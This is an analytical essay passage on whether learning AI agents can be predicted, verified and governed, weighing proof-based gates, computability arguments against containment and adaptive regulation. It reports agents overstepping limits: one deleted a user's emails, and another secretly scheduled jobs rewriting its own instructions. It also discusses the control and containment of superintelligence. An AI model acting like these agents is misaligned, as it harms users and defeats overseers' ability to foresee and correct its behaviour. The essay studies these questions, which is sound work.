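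In that kind of work, the learner writes a program and its proof, a small trusted checker accepts or rejects them, and the program doesn't change afterwards. It doesn't matter how the learner arrived at the program or whether it will write a worse one later. Dalrymple adds that a proof is harder to cheat on than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case. This is the clearest success for the view that a learner can be left free inside fixed limits, but it concerns what the learner makes, whereas an agent that deals with customers or patients acts in surroundings that nobody can hold fixed.

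### Whether the world model stays true

ARIA's *Funded projects* defines a proof certificate as an argument that a controller combined with a world model meets its specification. The proof therefore covers the world only as far as the model describes it. If roads, diseases or customers change in ways the model omits, the certificate is still mathematically valid but may no longer apply to them.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in the world with probability at least

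(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. To keep it at 99 per cent for 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in 100,000. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience. Showing that it is this low would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error, in conditions that stay the same, because n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The statistical problem therefore remains, but for the world model instead of the learner.

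Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour, which is especially hard to model, by listing what someone might do without assigning probabilities and requiring the verifier to prove safety in every case. The refund proof is an extreme example, since it allows the agent to request anything. In other settings, such caution makes a system less useful. If a self-driving car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and the model allows a pedestrian to step out 5 metres ahead, the car can go no faster than about 30 kilometres per hour, even if it reacts instantly. If the pedestrian may step out 1 metre ahead, the limit is about 13. The engineers have to choose between a more realistic model of pedestrians and a more useful car, and they must decide how much risk to accept because the proof doesn't determine it.

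Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system needs to model only one route to its goal, while a verifier has to cover all of them. People may also be unable to read the system's model, and a clumsy system can do serious harm without a plan.

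Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. Engineers can also check these assumptions while the system runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup takes over. In a car, the backup would have to bring the vehicle safely to a stop. Alternatively, the operator can approve the system for a limited period and verify it again at the end. The guarantee then resembles Fleetwood's restricted closure, because it holds only for a certain time and range of conditions.

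### Whether harm can be specified

ARIA (2026) promises "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". Such a proof would not show that the specification is right. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, with disputed borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone may depend on that person's health, savings or family. Engineers can write the specification in terms of something measurable instead, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system searches for actions that satisfy the measure.

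In the DNA example, a laboratory can prove that its machine will never make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, because this only requires comparing strings of letters. The difficulty begins with newly designed sequences, which can be dangerous without being on the list. Proving that the machine will never make a sequence that *could be used* to produce a pathogen requires knowledge of biology that nobody has in full.

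One solution is to specify something stricter than safety. A machine that rejects everything resembling a pathogen will reject some harmless sequences, but nobody has to settle exactly where the danger starts. Another is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of its parts. Engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even if they haven't defined what it means for its camera software to recognise a person correctly. Both solutions work when people can describe the bad outcome in physical terms, such as a collision, but they help less with deception or bad advice.

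Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. They also note that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is fair, since human ratings also capture what people want imperfectly. But a mistaken definition can cause a whole class of harmful actions to be certified as safe, while a mistaken rating affects one example among many. Ammann warns in her letter that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the risk will lie in the specifications, so her revised plan includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions in them. The plan also funds research on how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable.

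### What restriction costs

Restrictions also prevent useful work. Suppose the shop normally pays 200 refunds a day averaging $80, or $16,000, and one week a faulty product doubles the number of claims. The guarantee still holds, but the interface will refuse $12,000 a day in refunds that customers are owed. The shop can send the excess claims to its staff if it has enough people to handle them.

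The labour of proof has been a larger obstacle. According to SoTA Letters, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. AI is reducing this labour. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, which someone would have to write for a real system. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this effort becomes worthwhile over time, because developers can reuse good specifications and verification methods for each new system, whereas they have to repeat a full set of tests.

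Checking each action adds little delay. In McCann's measurements it took about half a millisecond, compared with 10 to 500 milliseconds for a typical web request. But McCann concedes that most existing agent frameworks mix computation with actions, and that nobody can add his kind of guarantee to them afterwards. Agents built on them would have to be rebuilt, which takes much more work, and a company that does this has to compete with others that do not. ARIA's experience suggests that such competition matters. Its original plan assumed that the most dangerous general-purpose systems might not become openly available, and ARIA now says that events have proved this wrong.

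The drawbacks are smallest where an agent has few ways to act and people can count the damage, as with payments, deleted files or access to a network. They are greatest for a general assistant that mainly gives advice. A gate can limit how much money the assistant moves, but the assistant's words affect the world through the people who read them, and McCann's proposal does not cover what models say.

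## The case that intelligent learners cannot be predicted

A gate can limit an agent's payments even if nobody knows what the agent will do, but someone still has to judge whether what it allows will cause harm. Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that nobody can judge this in advance for a sufficiently intelligent system. If they are right, better tests and larger samples will not help, because the obstacle lies in the nature of computation, thought or discovery.

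### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine which will happen for every program and every input. If a program D could do this, someone could write a program G that reads any program's code and uses D to determine whether that program would stop if given its own code as input. G runs for ever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if D's answer is "runs for ever". When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of D's answer, so the answer is wrong and D cannot exist.

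In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to most of what people want to know about programs. Rice's theorem states that if a property is non-trivial and semantic, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, and semantic if it depends only on what a program does with each input. "Never outputs a password" is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than 100 lines", because that depends on the program's text, and an algorithm can check it by counting the lines.

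Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply these ideas to a machine that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop.
2. An algorithm that could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people could also decide whether programs stop.
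3. So no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether harm will follow.
4. A superintelligent machine could run any program, and its input would be as complex as the state of the world.
5. So no algorithm can contain such a machine, in the sense of stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise.

For any program T and input I, one can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. The new program harms people if and only if T stops on I. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

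The best reply is that nobody needs a detector that works on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

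A problem that no algorithm can solve in general can still be solved in particular cases. The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as an example, is to find, among very simple computers with a given number of internal states, the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. No algorithm can solve it for every number of states. In 2021 the case of five states was still open, because nobody had proved that about 40 of the machines never stop. An online collaboration settled that case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which used special arguments for some of the hardest machines.

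Saying that engineers study particular programs isn't enough, because the harmful program in the construction is a particular program too. It runs whatever program its input contains, so no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will do harm. The same is true of an AI agent that will run any code a user sends it. CSER therefore adds that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a machine useless for the hardest problems, such as epidemics and poverty. That does not follow, because a system can work on epidemics without running every program it is given.

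In theory, a checker could completely assess a frozen network that produces a single output. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that such a network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its input has L bits, there are 2^L inputs to check. For a request of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, that is about 10^2408 inputs, far too many to check in practice. An agent calls the network repeatedly until it considers the task complete, which may never happen, so Turing's halting problem applies again. Limiting the number of calls removes the problem. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards.

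Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program will ever take a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. If programs may run for at most an hour, the gatekeeper can find out by running each one in isolation for an hour, but any much faster method must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. This is because a program can apply the gatekeeper's own method to itself, then open the safe if the verdict is "harmless" and do nothing if it is "harmful". Any verdict that the method reaches well before the hour is up will then be wrong.

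Without a time limit, an observer will eventually catch every program that opens the safe, but no method can identify every program that never will. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program a few lines long that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved that none exists, so nobody can certify that the program will never open the safe.

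Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle came from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to classify every program if there is a checkable list that contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. An adversary who knows the list can write harmless programs that are not on it, but cannot get a harmful one admitted.

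In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem may not apply to containment. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give the same output as a program that never touched the secret. Someone watching the memory could steal the secret, so containment depends on how a program works as well as on what it outputs, and is not the kind of semantic property that Rice's theorem covers. The correction is fair, because Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the semantic condition when they state the theorem. But their main construction relies on Turing's result rather than Rice's, so it still holds as long as nobody can observe the isolated part of the program. Fox still sees reasons to expect that no algorithm can decide containment.

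In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He treats self-modification as a computable operation that turns one program into the next. Rice's theorem then applies to the property "will still be safe after the next change", so no algorithm can decide it for every system, even if each is safe now. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem again rules out only an algorithm that works for every system. The refund agent can learn to treat customers quite differently while its daily budget still holds. Gumbau Mezquita rightly says that such barriers sacrifice generality, but they don't require the agent to stop learning.

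At most, computability theory shows that no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless, or do the same for all inputs to a program that can run any other program. It doesn't show how often a good method would be wrong. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

### Whether an agent can foresee its own decisions

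Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the computability argument too general, since a parallel argument would show that nobody can recognise a working calculator. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they propose an argument that applies to each highly intelligent system separately. It concerns what they call the prediction problem, which is how to tell in advance whether running an AI system will lead to acceptable outcomes, such as those in which humanity survives. They consider this problem more fundamental than giving AI systems the right values, because nobody can know that a system has the right values without knowing what it will tend to bring about.

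Their self-prediction argument can be set out in four steps:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If a simple procedure could predict whether a system will act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself.
3. The system would then know with certainty how its deliberation about safe and unsafe actions will end.
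4. So no such procedure exists for a sufficiently intelligent system.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the first premise intuitively plausible but do not claim to prove it. Deliberating means weighing reasons, and a reason that comes up late can change the result, so an agent cannot know the result without weighing the reasons. They think this follows from the structure of reasoning, not from human psychology.

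The argument depends heavily on requiring certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high confidence. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, someone can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They therefore concede that their argument does not cover procedures that give probabilities. This is a large concession, because statistical forecasters have only ever offered probabilities.

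They try to limit the concession in two ways. First, they would accept a probabilistic forecast only with a proof that its error stays within a known margin. That demand is reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it is hard to meet. Second, they cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which they read as showing that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. The controller of a dangerous AI would then be as complex as the AI and perhaps as dangerous. But the theorem applies to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, and a less than ideal regulator may be good enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without representing how the room loses heat.

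Someone can be certain that an agent will act safely without knowing what it will decide. The refund agent, for example, can know for certain that it will pay out no more than $20,000 today and still have to work out whom to pay. The argument applies only when the agent is deliberating about what the procedure predicts, such as whether it will deceive a user, and when nothing outside the agent determines the outcome.

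The word "simple" matters because an agent can easily run a procedure on itself only if the procedure is simpler than the agent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that an outside observer with detailed enough knowledge of someone's brain might predict whether the person will choose pasta or ratatouille. The person could not use the same method, because the calculation would take much more work than the decision. A predictor of an AI system could likewise be more complex than the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a predictor might itself be intelligent enough to need predicting, which would start a regress.

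A developer can predict what a frozen model will produce by running a copy on the same input with the random choices fixed. The copy is no simpler than the original, so the argument doesn't exclude it. Nobody has to trust the copy, because it runs in isolation and someone can inspect its output before the original acts. This method fails when the input isn't available in advance, as in a long task where each step depends on how other people respond. It also fails if the original has learned something since the developer made the copy.

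Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider designing systems that cannot run their own predictor. They find this unpromising because running the predictor is relatively simple, and they don't see how to stop a flexible learner from doing it. But the learner would need access to the predictor and its input data, such as the learner's own parameters. A developer can try to withhold these through computer security, without limiting the learner's intelligence.

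The available evidence also suggests that a learner can be predictable to others even when it predicts itself poorly. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, language models predicted their own behaviour poorly, while forecasts based on the behaviour of other models did considerably better.

The remaining claim is that no simple procedure can predict with certainty how every deliberation will end if the agent can first run the procedure on itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the argument in its current form should not discourage safety research, but they place the burden of proof on those who want to use highly intelligent systems. One can agree with them about the burden of proof without accepting the argument.

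### Foreseeing a win without foreseeing the moves

Several of these replies depend on the difference between predicting what a system will do and predicting what will come of it. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, since otherwise she could play as well as the program. Yet she can be almost sure that she will lose. Chess ratings put a number on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

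1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a difference of 400 points this is 0.91, and for 800 points it is 0.99. The formula contains no information about moves.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the same point using the Go program AlphaGo. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output. But they argue that expecting AlphaGo to win presupposes that winning is its goal, and that people don't know the goals of trained systems. If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, just as rabbits count as wanting carrots because they tend to eat them, then people must predict the system's behaviour before they can know its goal. If the goal is something the system acquired in training, it may differ from the one its designers intended. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it would start painting the ground if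 it were outside the maze with access to red paint. If programmers had built the goal in, knowing it would solve the prediction problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no sign that programmers will be able to do this for the most capable systems.

People cannot assume they know a trained system's goal. Chess ratings, though, come from results alone, so anyone who has seen a program win a thousand games can expect it to win the next one, whatever its goal is. But Bellot and colleagues showed that a record of past behaviour may not be enough to predict what a system will do in new conditions. To predict an outcome, people therefore need to know the system's goal, have a record of its behaviour in similar conditions, or have a barrier that makes other outcomes impossible. For a new kind of task, they may have none of these.

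### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as a book in 1957, attacks the idea that a science of history could predict where societies are heading. The preface contains a short argument:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So no such method can predict the future course of history.

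The second premise is plausible because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. A physicist who had predicted the equations of general relativity in 1900 would have discovered the theory that year. Popper also claims that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods, because it can complete the calculation only when the result has already arrived. He extends this claim to groups of predictors and infers that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

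Popper's argument also applies to a machine that makes discoveries, such as a system that designs drugs and chooses its next experiments based on what it finds. If the system's actions depend on discoveries that nobody can anticipate, nobody can anticipate those actions in detail. The argument has an advantage over the one about deliberation because it also applies to outside predictors. An outsider who predicted what the machine would discover would have made the discovery first.

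Popper's argument applies only to knowledge that is new to everyone. A teacher can predict what a pupil will find by measuring the sides of right-angled triangles, and a researcher can often predict what a machine will find when it repeats published work. Popper also allowed for conditional predictions in the social sciences, such as an economist's forecast that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. His argument rules out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, which is small for an agent that handles refunds and large for one that does research.

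People can also predict facts about a discovery without knowing its content. Suppose a machine has to find the prime factors of a 600-digit number. Nobody can say what the factors are without doing the work, but anyone can be sure that an answer will be correct if it passes a check. Similarly, a drug search confined to a list of 10,000 compounds will end with one of those compounds or with none. If chemists know that all of them are harmless at the doses in question, they can predict that any compound the search finds will be harmless, but they can't predict this if the machine may invent new compounds.

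Popper's argument is most troubling when the discovery is a flaw in the controls. Nobody can list every undiscovered security hole, and a machine that finds one has information its supervisors lack. A proof can rule out certain kinds of flaw in the software, but not flaws in anything the proof doesn't cover. At most, the argument shows that people cannot foresee the content of new discoveries or any behaviour that depends on that content. It does not rule out limits that hold whatever the machine discovers.

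### Systems built to keep producing novelty

Some researchers want to build machines that keep making discoveries indefinitely. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such systems, which they call open-ended, are inherently unpredictable. An ordinary reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. This objective is fixed, so someone who knows the reward can at least expect the trained system to favour actions that score well. An open-ended system has no fixed objective of this kind, and its design may push it away from whatever it did before.

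The argument defines an open-ended system by two conditions, novelty and learnability. Let L(t, s) be an observer's average error in predicting what the system will produce at time s, after watching it only up to time t. The system is *novel* if, for any such observer and any later product, there is a still later product with a larger error. It is *learnable* if watching for longer always reduces the error for a given product, that is, if L(t, s) falls as t increases and s stays the same. Novelty implies that an observer who stops learning will always face products that are harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues infer that nobody can certify an open-ended system once and for all.

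The natural reply is that observers can keep learning. The learnability condition guarantees that an observer who keeps watching will get better at predicting any given product, but the definition of open-endedness leaves open whether the observer can keep up as new products appear. Suppose L(t, s) is the error, at time t, in predicting the product made at time s. Three systems that all meet both conditions of the definition differ widely in how predictable they are. If L(t, s) = s − t, an observer who updates after every ten products never has an error above 10. If L(t, s) = s² − t², the error in predicting ten steps ahead rises from 300 at time 10 to 20,100 at time 1,000, and it keeps growing even for an observer who never stops watching. If L(t, s) = 1/t − 1/s, an observer who stops watching at time 100 never has an error above 0.01.

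Novelty also need not be harmful. A system that composes ever stranger music may satisfy the definition without endangering anyone. Sheth and colleagues define risk separately, as the harm an observer expects from a future product, and warn that later products may exceed a limit that earlier ones stayed within. That can happen, but it does not follow from novelty. They similarly concede that their two conditions alone do not imply that a system's alignment with human values will fail.

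They acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, so their evidence comes from agents that share some of the same features. In one incident, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and the software discarded an instruction to ask before acting. In another, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file that guided its behaviour, and people noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later. The first incident shows the danger of losing an instruction and has little to do with a drive for novelty. The nightly job is better evidence, because the agent was changing the rules that any forecast of its behaviour would have relied on.

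The argument therefore shows that no fixed forecast can stay equally good for everything an open-ended system will ever produce. It doesn't rule out short-term forecasts by people who keep learning, or lasting predictions that some kinds of harm will not occur.

### Yampolskiy's claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly that people cannot fully control advanced AI, whether or not they can predict it. He cites impossibility results from several fields. In his own argument, he distinguishes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car and its passenger. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by stopping at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses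 that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control must fail by imagining an AI that is given the order "Disobey!" Obeying the order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa. But no person or machine could carry out this order, so the paradox isn't specific to AI. It also has no bearing on controllability in the engineers' sense, because "Disobey!" doesn't specify a state for the system to reach. A car that stops whenever its passenger tells it to is controllable in that respect, even if it can't satisfy a contradictory order.

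His argument about the other kinds of control is more serious. A system that always obeys will carry out foolish and malicious orders. A system that overrides orders it considers bad takes the final decision away from people, and it may be wrong about those orders. Intermediate kinds of control sacrifice some obedience for some safety. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can have both complete control and complete safety with 100 per cent certainty, and he argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

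Complete certainty is a poor standard for choosing between real systems, because all of them fail it. If one design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, their risks over a century are about 9.5 per cent and 0.01 per cent. Both designs are uncontrollable by Yampolskiy's standard, despite this difference. One can still argue that even a 0.01 per cent risk to humanity's survival is too high, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk. It requires an estimate of the risk, which an impossibility proof doesn't provide.

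The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. The systems that companies and governments have to deal with now lie between these extremes. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that declaring safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach people will ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that no system can obey every order and also prevent every harm that an order might cause. He allows that a system that gives up some capability for control could be very beneficial with only limited risk, and engineers claim no more than that for aircraft.

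## The case for rules that are revised as systems change

The impossibility arguments mostly concern predictions that must hold for everything a system will ever do. Supporters of revisable rules think governments can regulate AI systems without such predictions. Regulators would keep measuring what the systems do, act on early signs of trouble, and change the rules when the systems change.

Suppose an assistant fails on 2 per cent of requests, and each month retraining and new uses move that rate up or down at random, typically by 0.2 percentage points. Random changes partly cancel out, so after n months the rate has typically moved by 0.2 × √n points. A forecast made today will be off by about 1.2 points in three years, or by 7.2 points if the changes all go in the same direction. A regulator who measures the rate accurately every month is never more than a month out of date, so the error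 stays at about 0.2 points in both cases. The regulator doesn't need to know why the rate is changing. The advantage disappears if a single month's change can be disastrous, or if the regulator can't do anything about what it finds.

### When to act and on how much evidence

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) base their case for revising rules as systems change on the study of complex systems, which have many interacting parts whose combined behaviour is hard to work out from the parts alone. In such systems, small changes can have large effects and faults can spread. For example, many companies build products on the same few AI models, so a minor defect in one model can affect every product built on it. Kolt and colleagues conclude that by the time officials properly understand a new system's effects, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

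Kolt and colleagues' first principle is to act early and on a large enough scale, and they cite pandemic policy as a precedent. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The case for strong measures can therefore get weaker as the evidence improves. Scale matters because a flaw in a popular trading program affects many firms at once. Human inspectors may be unable to check every firm, so Kolt and colleagues accept that automated oversight may be necessary despite its risks.

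Kolt and colleagues turn to climate and environmental policy for the structure of governance. In those fields, adaptive management means revising measures as new information arrives while keeping the overall goal. A fisheries agency, for example, sets a new quota each year after estimating the stock, but always aims to preserve the stock. Kolt and colleagues find that the main AI frameworks already allow for revision. The EU's AI Act is hard to amend as a whole, but officials can update some of its key provisions separately. But a rule that is easy to change won't necessarily improve with evidence. Any US president can revoke an executive order on AI, as President Trump did in January 2025 with the 2023 order.

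None of these frameworks specifies what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues think this may be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand. But this omission also lets a regulator ignore bad news indefinitely. A rule could instead specify what evidence would require officials to hold a review, while leaving the outcome open.

Kolt and colleagues' last principle concerns how much evidence a regulator should require. They suggest that officials may have to act on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Critics say such precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology to avoid unproven risks. Kolt and colleagues reply that when harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the losses from acting early often only add up.

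The difference can be large. Suppose interim tests suggest that a flaw in a software agent has affected 100 firms, that repairs cost $10,000 per firm, and that the number of affected firms doubles every week. Suspending the agent costs $2 million and stops the spread. If the flaw is real, acting now costs $3 million in total, and waiting six weeks for the final report costs $66 million, because by then 6,400 firms need repairs. If the flaw isn't real, acting now wastes $2 million and waiting costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the flaw is real. Acting now is cheaper on average if

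2 + p < 66p, so p > 2/65 ≈ 0.03

If the flaw instead reached 100 more firms each week, waiting would cost $9 million and p would have to be above 0.25. A regulator who expects exponential spread should therefore act on much weaker evidence.

But regulators have to know which kind of spread they face. Epidemiologists can estimate a virus's doubling time from a few weeks of cases, and they know from earlier epidemics what to look for. Regulators have no comparable record for most harms from AI, so anyone who wants a system banned can claim that its harms will multiply.

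### Enough responses for the disturbances

Acting early helps only if the regulator has a response that works. In 1956 the cyberneticist Ross Ashby expressed this as the law of requisite variety, under which a regulator needs enough distinct responses to offset the disturbances it must handle. The table shows an invented case in which an operator tries to keep a shopping assistant both safe and available.

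| Disturbance | Restore the old model | Block one type of request | Disconnect one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes the model careless | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Users find a request that reveals private data | Fails | Works | Fails |
| The price database fills with errors | Fails | Fails | Works |

Each response works against only one disturbance, so the operator needs all three. In general, if no response works against more than q disturbances, handling D disturbances takes at least D/q responses. An operator who cared only about safety would need just one response, shutting the assistant down, because that would stop the harm in every row. Shutting it down fails here because the operator also wants the assistant to stay available.

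*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the variety a system has from the variety it uses. A heater that can cope with a blizzard is no help in one if its owner has set it never to run at full power. A regulator may have the legal power to ban a product but never use it, because hospitals depend on the product. Variety also has a time dimension, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater is.

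A learning system can add rows to the table by creating new disturbances. If the assistant writes itself a tool for sending emails, the operator may face a disturbance for which it has no response. The operator can develop a new response or prevent the disturbance by limiting what the assistant can do. The refund interface with a daily budget is such a limit. It makes a whole class of disturbances harmless, so no one has to respond to them.

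### Four conditions of control

Chin and colleagues count requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This is different from the ability to command an AI system. A court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may lose control of its work even though no AI system has taken control of anything.

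One condition is the ability to set and change goals. When snow closes a road, a delivery company must change its route but can still aim to deliver on time. Similarly, a regulator needs the authority to replace a failing target without waiting for a new statute. For example, it might judge payment assistants by how many payments staff reverse. If staff stop checking the payments, the regulator must be able to choose another measure while keeping the goal of preventing fraud.

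The regulator also needs a working control loop, repeatedly observing the system, deciding what to do and intervening. It sees mainly what developers and operators report, so it needs its own access to logs and tests. Someone must be responsible for interpreting the results. The decision must then reach the system in use, which is impossible if thousands of people have downloaded the model and run it themselves. The third condition is requisite variety, which means the regulator needs a range of measures between a warning letter and a ban.

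The remaining condition is that the subsystems' goals agree well enough with the goal of the whole. A delivery company can't steer each truck, so it relies on bonuses and schedules that give drivers a reason to arrive on time. A regulator likewise relies on developers having a reason to report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $1 million, and hiding it costs $5 million if the regulator finds out, which happens one time in ten. Hiding then costs $500,000 on average, so a developer that cares only about money will hide the incident. The regulator can change this by raising either the penalty above $10 million or the chance of discovery above 20 per cent.

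Chin and colleagues point out that variety and alignment often conflict. If a company dictates every turn its drivers make, they will obey but be unable to go around an accident. If a regulator had to approve every software repair, developers would follow its rules more closely but fix dangerous flaws more slowly.

The four conditions are more useful for finding a failure than for certifying success. If a regulator has no access to logs, it lacks a control loop, and better rules will not help. But Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on context, so their framework cannot determine how accurate the sensing must be or how wide the range of responses must be.

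### Whether a regulator needs a model

An opponent could object that governing by revision still requires a predictive model, because choosing a response means knowing what it will do. Chin and colleagues themselves hold that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. They cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, which people usually quote as a slogan: "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system".

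The theorem is narrower than the slogan. Let s be the state of a system, r the regulator's response and z the outcome that the two produce together. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs and rises as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem states that among the regulators that make H as small as possible, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state. Its behaviour is then a function, r = h(s).

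To see why, suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Overall, one of these outcomes is at least as common as the other. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to that outcome, the outcomes would become more concentrated and H would fall, so the original regulator was not the best. A best regulator may still use several responses in one state if they all lead to the same outcome, but dropping all but one of them makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcomes.

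The "model" in the slogan is only the function h. The table of disturbances and responses is a model in this sense, although it doesn't explain how the assistant works and can't be used to forecast anything. A regulator that always gives the same response is also a model if that response is best in every state. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result either, since the temperature of a room that a heater holds at exactly 40 degrees has zero entropy.

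Part of the objection still holds, because somebody has to find a function h that works. The operator in the table must know that restoring the old model will fix the carelessness. This is a short-term prediction about a single intervention, and the operator can test it within hours. Rules are harder to test because companies respond to them. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, warns that firms restructure their products to stay below regulatory thresholds, and proposes simulating such responses before adopting a rule. His evidence comes from research on why engineering students drop out, so it gives little support to any particular forecast about AI companies. But he is right that a regulator needs some idea of how firms will react. Governing by revision therefore still involves prediction, but it replaces one long-term forecast with many short-term ones that can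 be corrected from experience.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

Revision is slow if every new version of a system needs its own permit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires makers of medical software to get new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed them to get permission for planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The 2024 edition calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment, and explicitly covers continuous learning, in which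 software updates the model automatically.

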